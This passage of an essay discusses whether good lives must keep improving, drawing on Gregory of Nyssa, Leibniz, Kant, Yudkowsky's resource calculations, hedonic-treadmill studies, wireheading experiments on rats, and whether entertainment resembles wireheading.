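Mathematicians are in a different position, because they hope to discover things that nobody knows. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, which relied on checking far more cases than a person could follow. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought they were unhappy less because they doubted the theorem than because they wanted to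 understand why it was true. If understanding is the goal, a proof by machine can leave mathematicians with plenty to do. If a machine could also explain its proofs better than any person, it would take over some of that work, but mathematicians would still have to follow the explanations themselves.

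## Lives that must keep getting better

Yudkowsky's condition of continuous improvement requires every good life to keep getting better. A mathematician who learns from a machine's proofs can still improve in this way, by understanding more each year. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he adds that people should look forward to the improvements without knowing exactly what they will be.

The condition requires more than novelty or challenge. A chess player who met a new opponent of her own strength every day would have plenty of both, yet her life might be no better at ninety than at thirty. The condition may also take more resources to meet than any of Yudkowsky's others, because a life that must improve by a fixed percentage every year could eventually need more than the universe contains.

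### Gregory, Leibniz and Kant

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, gave the idea a religious form in *The Life of Moses*. He argued that goodness has no limit, so human perfection must consist in continuing to grow rather than in reaching a finished state. His model is Moses, who has met God in the burning bush and on Mount Sinai but still asks to see God's glory. Gregory concluded that truly seeing God means never losing the desire to see more of him. He compared people without a firm footing in the good to climbers on a sandhill, who take long strides but slide back.

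In *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, a note from 1689 or 1690 (translated by Donald Rutherford, 2014), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz says that if he stayed in the same state, "however elevated", he would feel no pleasure, only a stupor. He thought the whole universe grew like a plant or an animal, except that it never reached full maturity and never declined. At the end of *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714, translated by Jonathan Bennett, 2004), he argues that happiness can always keep growing because God is infinite. Nobody can ever know God completely, so even the blessed must keep moving on to new pleasures and perfections.

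In his note, Leibniz moves too quickly from change to improvement. A traveller who spends the spring in Rome and the summer in Venice changes her state but doesn't necessarily improve it. Leibniz also rejected a series of equally good states, but because he thought it would leave God no room to act. That may give a creator a reason to prefer a world that keeps improving, but it does not show that the traveller would sink into a stupor.

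Immanuel Kant made the best-known objection to endless progress in his essay "The End of All Things" (1794). He imagines a man whose life is going as well as it can and who constantly gets closer to the highest good, which is perfect virtue together with the happiness it deserves. Even this man can't be content with the prospect of changing for ever, because his present state will "always remain an ill compared with a better one" (translation quoted in Woo, 2024, *Examining a Late Development in Kant's Conception of Our Moral Life*). An infinite progress is therefore also an infinite series of ills. Kant thought the man could be content only if he expected to reach the highest good one day.

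But being worse than something else does not make a thing bad. A cellist who will play better next year has no reason to count this year's playing as bad. Kant has a stronger case about virtue, since someone who falls short of her duty is at fault even if she fell further short last year. Leibniz had also suggested in his *New Essays on Human Understanding* that people continually overcome discomforts too slight to notice, and that these small victories add up to pleasure. If he was right, the imperfection that remains at each stage helps make progress enjoyable.

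Kant thought standing still would be no better. Just before his objection to progress, he writes that the idea of an end to all change outrages the imagination. Theopolis Institute's *Kantian Eschatology* (2017) quotes his description of nature as "rigid and as it were petrified", with a person's last thought and last feeling fixed for ever. For a being who is aware of existing only in time, he says, this would be like annihilation. He mentions the traditional picture in which the saved always sing the same hallelujah and the damned always utter the same lament. Since neither endless change nor changelessness satisfies reason, Kant concludes that we can only think of a person as progressing for ever while their underlying moral disposition stays the same.

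Woo reads the essay as a break with Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), which had argued for immortality because people can approach moral perfection only through endless progress. The passage about changelessness makes the break look less complete, because Kant seems dissatisfied with both alternatives. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that a person can find contentment in knowing that he has done his often bitter duty. A person can have that contentment whether or not better years are coming. In *Why Kant's Hope Took a Historical Turn in Practical Philosophy*, Woo (2023) suggests that Kant also began to place more hope in the progress of the human species, partly because endless striving offered the individual no prospect of satisfaction.

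### The treadmill

Gregory and Leibniz assumed that each step upwards would bring fresh joy. Psychologists have doubted this because people get used to things. A woman may be delighted with her new car in May and hardly think about it in June. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared this to a treadmill. The tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a change for better or worse is now called the hedonic treadmill. Yudkowsky finds this unsurprising in evolved creatures, since an animal that rested happily once it had enough food and offspring would usually leave fewer descendants than one that kept looking for more.

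In a simple model of the treadmill, a woman's happiness depends on the gap between her circumstances and what she is used to, and half of any gap disappears each year. If her circumstances improve once by 4 points, her happiness rises from 0 to 4, then falls to 2, 1 and ½ over the next three years. If they improve by 4 points every year, her happiness just after each improvement is 4, then 6, then 7, and it approaches 8. She can therefore stay happy by improving her circumstances at a steady pace, and needs to speed up only if she wants her happiness to keep rising. But if her circumstances stop improving, even at a very high level, she ends up no happier than she was at the start.

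A treadmill this strict would make Yudkowsky's condition almost compulsory. The evidence usually cited for it is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois lottery, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents within the past year or so. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5 and how much they enjoyed seven ordinary pleasures, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

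| Group | Number | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

In this study, the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though people often retell it as if everyone had ended up equally happy. The winners were not significantly happier, but with 22 people in each group, the estimated difference could easily have been wrong by half a standard deviation. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone's happiness returning to its earlier level. Their most interesting result is that the winners enjoyed everyday pleasures less, which fits the idea that an extraordinary event makes ordinary ones seem dull by comparison.

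Later researchers followed the same people for years. In 2007 Richard Lucas reported on 679 Germans who had been surveyed for about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Their life satisfaction fell substantially and recovered very little. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener had already found that about a quarter of the people in a 17-year German survey were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five. Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon concluded in 2006 that people adapt, but often incompletely, and that most return to being mildly happy rather than neutral.

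In the best study of lottery winners, published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and twenty-two years after the draw, and compared winners with players who had had the same chance of winning. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effect was small, about 0.04 of a standard deviation for every $100,000 won. If it grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would raise satisfaction by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which a study the size of Brickman's would usually fail to detect.

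But the Swedish winners gained less in happiness than in satisfaction. When people report their satisfaction, they judge how their lives are going, and a rich man may sensibly judge that his life is going well even if he feels no more cheerful than he used to. More recent evidence also suggests that some benefits of money fade quickly. In a trial reported in 2024, Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave a thousand Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but did not improve mental health after the first year.

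Together, these studies support only a partial hedonic treadmill. People don't adapt completely, and when they do adapt, they return to a mildly happy level. They can therefore go on enjoying a good life that has stopped getting better, which weakens the case for perpetual improvement.

### How long the universe could keep up

In a post of 11 January 2009, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could escape the hedonic treadmill by improving her life before she got used to the last improvement. LessWrong's readers later discussed the post again under the title *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*. He began with a joke about having the best orgasm of one's life every year, each at least 10 per cent better than the last. If an ordinary orgasm releases a microgram of chemicals in the brain's pleasure centres, and pleasure is proportional to the amount, the chemicals would collapse into a black hole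 in less than 1,200 years.

His serious calculation concerns the resources a mind would need. Suppose the value of its life grows as the *k*-th power of those resources, so that if *k* is 3, doubling them makes life eight times as good. If value must rise by a fraction *g* every year, it will have grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᵀ after *T* years. If resources can grow by a factor of *R* at most, value can grow by no more than *R*ᵏ. The improvement has to stop when the two are equal:

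*T* = *k* ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*)

Yudkowsky supposes that *k* is 3, *g* is 2 per cent and *R* is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mind then needs ten times as many resources every 350 years and runs out of them after about 28,000 years.

| How value grows with resources | 10% better each year | 2% better each year | 0.2% better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*k* = 1) | 1,900 years | 9,300 years | 92,000 years |
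| As the square (*k* = 2) | 3,900 years | 18,600 years | 184,000 years |
| As the cube (*k* = 3) | 5,800 years | 28,000 years | 277,000 years |

Because the formula contains the logarithm of *R*, extra resources add very little time. In Yudkowsky's example, a universe a thousand times larger would add only about a thousand years. If a tenth as many people shared the universe, each would get another 350 years. But somebody who settled for a tenth of the annual improvement could live about ten times as long.

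Even 28,000 years is too high, because a factor of 10⁸⁰ assumes a mind that started with a single atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, so its resources could grow by a factor of only 10⁵⁴, which would last about 19,000 years. The speed of light sets a tighter limit. At the same rate, the mind would need all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, perhaps 10⁶⁸ atoms, in less than 15,000 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the mind could not have reached the far side by then.

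No constant percentage improvement can continue forever under this limit. A mind that spread outwards at the speed of light could fill a volume that grew as the cube of time. That volume would increase eightfold each time its radius doubled, but each doubling would take twice as long as the last, whereas a 2 per cent annual improvement needs another eightfold increase in resources every 315 years. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that storage is even more restricted, because the number of bits that fit inside a sphere without forming a black hole grows only as the square of its radius. That limit is remote, since a sphere one metre in radius could in principle hold about 10⁷⁰ bits, but steady percentage growth would eventually reach it.

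### How value grows with the size of a mind

These figures depend on the assumption that value grows as a power of resources. If value instead doubled with every bit added to the mind, an improvement of 2 per cent a year would need only one more bit about every 35 years. The 28,000 years of improvement that would use up the universe under the first assumption would then take about 800 bits, enough to store a hundred letters of text.

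Each added bit doubles the number of patterns a memory can hold, but it is hard to believe that it also doubles the value of a life. Yudkowsky considers a brain that records the strength of its pleasures as numbers in a common 64-bit format. The largest number in that format is about 10³⁰⁸, so pleasure could grow by 10 per cent a year for nearly 7,500 years without any more memory. But changing a single bit could then make somebody 10¹⁵⁴ times as happy. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know what turns bits into an experience, so he can't say whether recording a larger number would create more pleasure.

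Yudkowsky also discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who noted that an investment earning 2 per cent a year would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years. Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe does not contain that many atoms, and Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of each atom. Even if Hanson is right, a thing can be worth far more without being equally enjoyable. Yudkowsky gives the example of a memory card listing the longest-running Turing machines with up to 10,000 states. He could understand a mathematician who thought it worth more than the rest of the universe, but nobody could appreciate most of its contents without unlimited computing power.

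Value might even grow more slowly than any power of resources. In surveys, people's happiness tends to rise by about the same amount each time their income doubles, so an extra $20,000 means much less to someone earning $200,000 than to someone earning $20,000. If a growing mind's life also improved by one point each time its resources doubled, the 10⁵⁴-fold increase available to a human brain would add only 179 points. Income is a poor stand-in for the size of a mind, but the comparison suggests that Yudkowsky's cube may be optimistic.

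The answer also depends on what counts as getting better. Suppose a woman wants her life to improve each year by 2 per cent of its original value, instead of 2 per cent of its latest value. After a thousand years it will be 21 times as good as at the start, compared with 400 million times if the gains were compounded. If value is proportional to resources, she would run out of atoms only after about 5 × 10⁵⁵ years, and other limits, such as the energy supply that Krauss and Starkman discuss, will stop her long before then. Under the logarithmic rule, however, even a fixed gain of one point every ten years would use up all the atoms in less than 1,800 years.

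A life could also improve for ever by smaller and smaller amounts. If it got better by 10 points in the first century, 5 in the second, 2½ in the third and so on, it would always be improving, but its total gain would never reach 20 points. Such a life would satisfy the wording of Yudkowsky's rule with finite resources, though after a few dozen centuries nobody could notice the improvement.

### Improvements that people can notice

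Yudkowsky's main reason for demanding a percentage gain is Weber's law. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ernst Weber found that people can tell two weights apart only if the difference is a large enough fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 2 per cent, someone who can notice 20 grams added to one kilogram would need 200 grams added to ten kilograms. Much the same holds for brightness and loudness, except when they are very weak or very strong. If people perceive improvements in their lives this way, a fixed gain will eventually become too small to notice.

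But Weber's law is about how large an improvement must be for someone to notice it, not how often she needs to notice one. A life that got 0.2 per cent better every year would be noticeably better after ten years. If she were content with one noticeable improvement of 2 per cent each century, the resources in Yudkowsky's example would last for 2.8 million years. She would need more frequent improvements only if she adapted so completely to each one that she couldn't enjoy what she already had.

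The law also probably doesn't apply to most of what makes a life better. Weber studied sensations that vary in intensity. A man who befriends his neighbour, or finally understands why his father left home, can notice what he has gained without comparing its size with everything else he has. A tenth friend might matter less to him than the first, but not because he couldn't tell he had made one.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a mind may need to grow in proportion to its size to make sense of its own memories. A larger brain would form larger memories, and would then need to be even larger to hold them. That follows only if the mind records as much as it can. A mind that kept the same amount from every year would need to grow by only a fixed amount each year.

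### A life on a high plateau

People seem to care whether a life gets better or worse over time. In 1991 the philosopher David Velleman asked readers to compare two lives that contain the same total amount of good. One starts badly and steadily improves, while the other starts well and steadily declines. Most people think the first life is better. This supports the view that improvement has some value of its own, beyond helping people reach a higher level.

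Improvement can't matter more than everything else, though. Suppose one woman's life is worth 90 points every year, while another's starts at 10 and rises slowly to 90 in its final year. Only the second life keeps getting better, but the first is better in every year except the last. It would be absurd to spoil someone's childhood so that her life could improve for longer.

Judging lives by their direction can also lead people astray. In 2001 Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked students to rate the life of a fictional woman who died suddenly after many very happy years. Other students read the same story with five more years that were pleasant, but less so. This second group rated her life as less desirable, although it contained everything good in the shorter life plus some pleasant years. That judgement implies that the woman was better off dying than living through years she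 enjoyed.

So a life might reach a high level and stay there while its contents changed. A musician could learn a new quartet every month, each as rewarding as the last, without playing any better after a century. She would have learnable novelty and challenge but no continuous improvement. One of Yudkowsky's readers explained why such a life might still be unsatisfying. Variety helps with the boredom of reading the same book every day, but someone who gets a new book every day may stop being excited about new books.

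Ups and downs may help with the second. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement* suggested rotating one's pleasures wherever lasting improvement was impossible. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a stereo that turns itself down too slowly for the listener to notice, then jumps pleasantly back up, and can repeat this for ever without getting louder overall. Tricking people into thinking their lives were improving would be objectionable, but hunger before dinner and winter before spring have a similar effect without deceiving anyone. Under the strict treadmill in the earlier model, the falls would cancel out the rises. Real people adapt incompletely, so the falls need not cancel out the rises for them, as long as the low points are still reasonably good.

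### Raising the baseline

Another way to deal with the treadmill is to raise the level to which happiness returns. David Pearce, a British philosopher, proposed this in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He wants to use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering and make people much happier by nature. People's moods would still rise and fall with events, but within a higher range, so even the worst days would feel good.

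Suppose a person's mood varies between −5 and 5, and Pearce's proposal would add 7 to every value, so that it varied between 2 and 12. Good news would still cheer her up by the same amount, and a mistake would still make her feel worse than if she had avoided it, so her feelings could still guide her actions. Constant stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, by contrast, would feel the same whatever happened. Pearce's proposal would also need no growth in resources, because the person could return to the higher baseline indefinitely.

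It is less clear that people can shift the whole range without changing anything else. In 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation who feels almost no pain and scored zero on tests for anxiety and depression. Pearce and others have found her case encouraging. But she often burned or cut herself without noticing at first, and she was unusually forgetful. Pain may need to be unpleasant, not just less pleasant than usual, to make someone take her hand off a stove immediately. Pearce suggests that automatic systems could protect people instead, though nobody has yet built one that does everything pain does.

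Yudkowsky is wary of removing the treadmill. He suspects that people enjoy good events partly by comparing them with other events, and thinks that removing the tendency to get used to things would come close to removing boredom as a value. He usually considers changing the environment before changing minds, but he makes an exception for the set point, the level of happiness that a person's genes are supposed to fix. If no improvement in people's surroundings could make much lasting difference to their happiness, he would delete the set point without hesitation.

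The idea of such a set point comes largely from twin studies. Yudkowsky reports that genes may account for up to 80 per cent of the variation in happiness, while one of his readers had seen a figure of 50 per cent. Both figures resemble 1996 estimates by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who attributed to genes roughly half of the variation at any one time and about 80 per cent of the part that stays stable over the years. A 2015 review combining many twin studies put the overall share at 36 per cent.

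None of these figures shows that happiness is fixed. Genes explain about 80 per cent of the variation in height among people who grow up in similar conditions, but average height in several countries has risen by ten centimetres or more in little more than a century. The lasting effects of disability and lottery prizes also count against a set point as rigid as the one Yudkowsky describes, so his condition for an exception probably isn't met. Pearce could reply that someone who has been gloomy all her life need not wait for proof that nothing else will work.

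Some people would refuse the change. One of Yudkowsky's readers said his low baseline was part of who he was and made him create things. He might be right about himself, and a change he chose would be easier to justify than one others imposed. For someone who wanted it, a higher baseline could make a long life pleasant without making it worthwhile, since she might be just as cheerful carving table legs as playing the cello.

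## Whether entertainment is a form of wireheading

Pearce hoped to make people happier while leaving their moods responsive to events. Wireheading, or producing the reward signal directly, breaks the link between mood and events. Some critics think entertainment already does this in a mild form. A man who plays a video game all evening may feel that he is exploring a continent and growing more powerful, but he hasn't gone anywhere or become any stronger. If the critics are right, a future full of excellent games would be much worse than it sounds.

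### Rats with a pedal

The idea of wireheading comes from experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist working in Montreal, put a rat in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to send short bursts of current into its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a burst. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would work to give themselves the current.

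In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that when a pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered a rewarding current to the brain, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 with the electrode in the best place. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and accepted more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would accept to eat.

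Even direct stimulation of the brain can lose its appeal, as it did for some rats. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed a pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven imagined people in the same position. In his story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a man starves to death, smiling, while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's stories helped spread the word "wirehead" for such an addict. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a milder case from real life. A woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain found that it also aroused her, and she used it all day, neglecting her family and developing a sore on the finger that turned the dial.

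### Wanting without liking

These rats may not have been in bliss. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that in the 1980s most researchers, including themselves, thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate or looked for any reward, but they still licked their lips normally when somebody put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

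Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", a pull towards a reward, from liking it. In an experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. The users said both were worthless, and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" in quotation marks because it can also conflict with what a person has decided she wants, as when an addict sincerely wishes to stop.

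A wirehead might be someone in constant bliss, or someone who can't stop pressing a button that no longer pleases her. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters has reason to envy only the first. Because people can keep doing something they no longer enjoy, the hours they spend on a game are poor evidence of how much they enjoy it.

### The argument against entertainment

The case against entertainment runs as follows:

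1. Wireheading is bad because it produces the signal without the thing signalled.
2. Entertainment produces the signals of learning, achievement and company without those things.
3. So entertainment is bad in the same way.

People regularly compare entertainment to wireheading in online discussions. One of Yudkowsky's readers, self-described as fairly wealthy and quite fit, had spent just over a thousand hours in three years on *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game. He thought its steady trickle of gold and experience points made playing it "akin to wireheading". Another forum commenter argued that the brain rewards people with a sense of triumph for doing things, which is hard in the real world and easy in games, and that "video games are a low-level form of wireheading". A third called games "artificially easy relative to the rest of life, with comparatively hollow rewards".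 He asked whether this hollowness became bad only beyond some threshold or counted a little against every game.

Critics have also noticed how much games resemble work. Reason's *Young Men Are Playing Video Games Instead of Getting Jobs* calls them "employment simulators", because they set assignments and reward dedication with skills and awards. *A sense that one has completed, with digital certainty, a task* discusses an article by David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, who asked what people are really doing when they play role-playing and shooting games. That piece's title suggests that they are enjoying the feeling of having finished something. Yudkowsky himself asks, "what is a computer game except synthetic work?"

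A programmer on the same forum objected to the charge of hollowness. He argued that if an activity is hollow unless it serves some grand purpose, then everything is hollow, because workplaces and nations have no such purpose either. He was learning Haskell, a programming language, for fun. It did nothing for his job or any larger cause, yet he expected his critic to think better of it than of a video game. He preferred fun that was "tied up with the rest of reality". This is a better standard, but the critic must then say which parts of reality a particular game leaves out.

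Evidence from biology suggests that a signal can often occur without the thing it normally indicates. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. In 2007 Yudkowsky applied the biologists' idea of a superstimulus to video games and to sweets, which are richer in sugar and fat than anything our ancestors could find. Companies earn money when customers keep coming back, whether or not the customers gain what the signal used to indicate. But a superstimulus can still provide what it signals, as a cultivated strawberry does by being larger and sweeter than a wild one while still having the food value of fruit.

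### Five pastimes

The claim that entertainment supplies only signals is much truer of some pastimes than of others.

| Pastime | What is real | What is only signalled |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | The money | Skill, and often winning itself |
| Idle game | A little planning | Growth and achievement |
| Online role-playing game | Friends, teamwork, some skill | Power, wealth and heroism |
| Novel | What the reader comes to understand | The company of the characters |
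| Chess with a friend | Skill, knowledge and friendship | Almost nothing |

A woman who bets a pound across twenty lines of a slot machine and gets 30 pence back has lost 70 pence, but many machines play the same sort of music as for a win. In 2010 Mike Dixon and colleagues found that novice players' skin responded to such losses much as it did to real wins. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (2014) links wanting to the anticipation of a result and liking to the result itself, so a gambler may be gripped while the reels spin and get little pleasure when they stop, yet lose real money that she needs for rent.

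In an idle game such as *Cookie Clicker*, the player clicks on a picture of a cookie, then buys grandmothers and factories that bake more cookies for her. Soon the total rises even while she sleeps. She can learn something by working out the best order to buy things in, but once she has done that, the rising total doesn't mean she is still learning.

Online role-playing games are harder to judge. A player's sword and title exist only in the game, but some battles in *World of Warcraft* have needed up to forty people, a strategy and a good deal of preparation. One of Yudkowsky's readers had a friend who kept a calendar of them. In 2007 Helena Cole and Mark Griffiths surveyed 912 players of such games, and about three-quarters said they had made good friends there. The respondents had volunteered, so they were probably more sociable than most players. Still, some of these friendships are clearly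 real. Mats Steen, a Norwegian with a muscle-wasting disease, spent much of his last ten years in *World of Warcraft* and died in 2014, aged 25. His parents had thought he was lonely. When they announced his death on his blog, players all over Europe sent messages, and several travelled to his funeral.

We can learn little about what is real in an activity from how it looks on a screen. *Video! Game! Addiction!* describes an American drone operator who bombed people in Afghanistan from an air-conditioned building near Las Vegas. He also played *World of Warcraft*, where he chose targets on a screen as he did at work but killed no one. In his dreams, the game's characters ran across the desert in infrared.

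Someone who reads *Middlemarch* to feel less lonely gets the feeling of company from Dorothea Brooke without gaining a friend. He may still learn a lot about vanity and marriage from a novelist who had thought hard about both. It is less certain that novels make people better at understanding those around them. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that reading a few pages of literary fiction helped people recognise emotions in photographs of eyes, but in 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues failed to repeat the result with a larger group.

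When someone plays chess with a friend, almost everything she feels is accurate. If she feels that she has outthought her friend, she has. The war between the two armies is pretend, but both players know that.

Whether a game teaches someone a great deal or merely keeps them occupied may also depend on how they play it. One player of *League of Legends*, a competitive team game, noticed that he had to think hard to play well but could play at a mediocre level with little thought.

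The argument does not apply to some entertainment, because the pleasure it gives is not a sign of anything else. A joke can be funny without teaching anybody anything, and a tired nurse who watches a silly film wants a rest and gets one. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky admits that he never got round to writing about humour, but says a world without laughter would be sad.

### The experience machine

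Premise 1, that wireheading is bad because the thing signalled is missing, depends on whether anything matters besides how life feels. Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their heads, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and come out briefly every two years to choose their next experiences. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, because he thought people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person, and that somebody floating in a tank is not brave, kind or clever.

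People inside the experience machine falsely believe that what they experience is real. Wireheading need not involve such a false belief. A wirehead who controls the switch may know exactly what she is doing, just as a reader of *Middlemarch* knows that Dorothea Brooke never lived. So a person could object to the machine because it gives her false beliefs without objecting to entertainment.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse the machine mainly because they prefer the life they already have. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could now leave. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 46 per cent when they were told nothing about their real lives, and 50 per cent when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

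If people cared most about living in reality, far more should have chosen to leave. But the Monaco result is also hard for hedonists to explain, since anyone who wanted only pleasure would have had good reason to try life as a rich artist. Many of the students seem to have been attached to the lives they knew, and they may also have felt loyal to their friends and families, even after hearing that these were part of the simulation. Each version of the story had only about two dozen respondents, so any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

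Dan Weijers (2014) tried to control for people's preference for the familiar. When he used Nozick's own story, 84 per cent refused the machine. He then described a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the changes. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and now he must choose one or the other for the rest of his life. About 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would accept Nozick's machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. Some people seem to have objected more to the tank and electrodes than to losing reality.

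These studies undermine Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone would refuse for the reason he gave. They do not show that pleasure is all that matters, since more than four in ten people chose reality even for Boris, whose real life was much less pleasant.

### Whether a wirehead is missing anything

Hedonists reply that nothing is wrong with wireheading if it really is pleasant. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people want real friends and real achievements because these have usually made them happy, and that the desire persists even in an imaginary case where happiness no longer depends on them. He may be right about where the desire comes from, but people can come to value something for its own sake after first wanting it for its effects, as they seem to have done with novelty.

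Yudkowsky's readers argued over the same point. One said that anyone who became a being of pure pleasure, even briefly, would never want it to stop. Another answered that people whose brains had turned to jelly would not complain either, and that a wireheaded brain "doesn't work any more". The hedonist asked what it no longer worked for, since it could still have sensations and people have no duty to pursue evolution's goals. That objection is fair, but the reply about jelly is also sound, because if a change would have made a person content with anything, her contentment afterward cannot show that the change was good.

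Yudkowsky answers that people value things outside their own minds. He cares whether the person he loves is a human being or a realistic chatbot that feels nothing, "even if I don't know". He adds, "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." In *31 Laws of Fun* he warns against giving people artificially perfect partners. Other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, so a partner designed to suit someone would simplify their life in a way he thinks we should avoid.

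People can care about things other than their own experiences. Suppose a mother must choose between her son being safe while she believes he has died, and her son dying while she believes he is safe. Many parents would choose his safety, though it would make them miserable. A hedonist can answer that this mother is giving up her own good for her son's, so the example doesn't show that anything besides experience makes a person's own life go better. But someone deciding how to live often doesn't need to settle that question. If she wants friends, an imitation of friendship will not give her what she wants, whichever theory of welfare is correct.

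This supports a weaker version of premise 1. A signal without its object is bad for someone who wants the object, and the more it replaces the object, the worse it is. A wirehead who never lets go of the switch loses everything else she wanted, while a man who plays an idle game on the bus loses very little. But if he played it every evening because it felt like progress, when he had meant to learn the piano, it would be reasonable to compare him to the wirehead.

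### Skipping to the next video

Entertainment can also fail by the hedonist's own standard. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments on skipping from one video to another, or forward within a video. In the first, 140 Americans spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. The typical participant skipped eight times among the dull videos and four times among the interesting ones. In another study, 81 per cent of students said they would rather be able to skip, and most expected it to make them less bored. Later studies tested this expectation by having each person watch once with the freedom to skip and once without, and rate their boredom from 1 to 7.

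| Study | People | Boredom without skipping | Boredom with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students predicted | 231 | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Students, between videos | 159 | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Students, within one video | 166 | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Students, on YouTube | 174 | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Adults, between articles | 178 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Adults, between videos | 175 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The students were wrong about themselves, but the effect was small and disappeared in the two studies of older and more varied adults. The design also favoured the effect, because in most of the studies Tam and Inzlicht deliberately chose videos that were about equally interesting, so skipping could never lead to anything much better. The effect was weakest on YouTube, where students could find something better, and they were just as satisfied there when they were free to skip. Giving up on a bad film may therefore be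 a good decision when there are better ones to watch.

The adults who had been free to skip first were more bored when they later had to stay with a single video or article. In the last study, when people could skip, they also felt more strongly that they were missing other videos. An endless supply of alternatives might therefore spoil whatever a person is watching, much as Yudkowsky thinks a shortcut that is always available spoils a game.

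The evidence that boredom makes people reach for media is mixed too. Drody, Ralph and colleagues (2022), in *Boredom and Media Multitasking*, showed people videos meant to alter their level of boredom, then gave them a memory task during which they could play an unrelated video. They found no direct evidence that boredom made people play it, but the test was weak because everyone was about equally bored by the end of the task. *Connected by Boredom*, a review of research on excessive technology use, describes a theory that people who repeatedly use their phones to escape boredom begin to reach for them when they feel even slightly bored. That would resemble the cocaine users' "wanting", though a habit can form without addiction.

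Research on social media feeds has mostly found small average harms. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* offers preliminary evidence that watching short videos leaves people less prepared to change tasks, which concerns attention more than enjoyment. In a trial reported in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election and compared them with people who stopped for only one week. On average, the longer break made people feel better by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, though some people may have gained a great deal.

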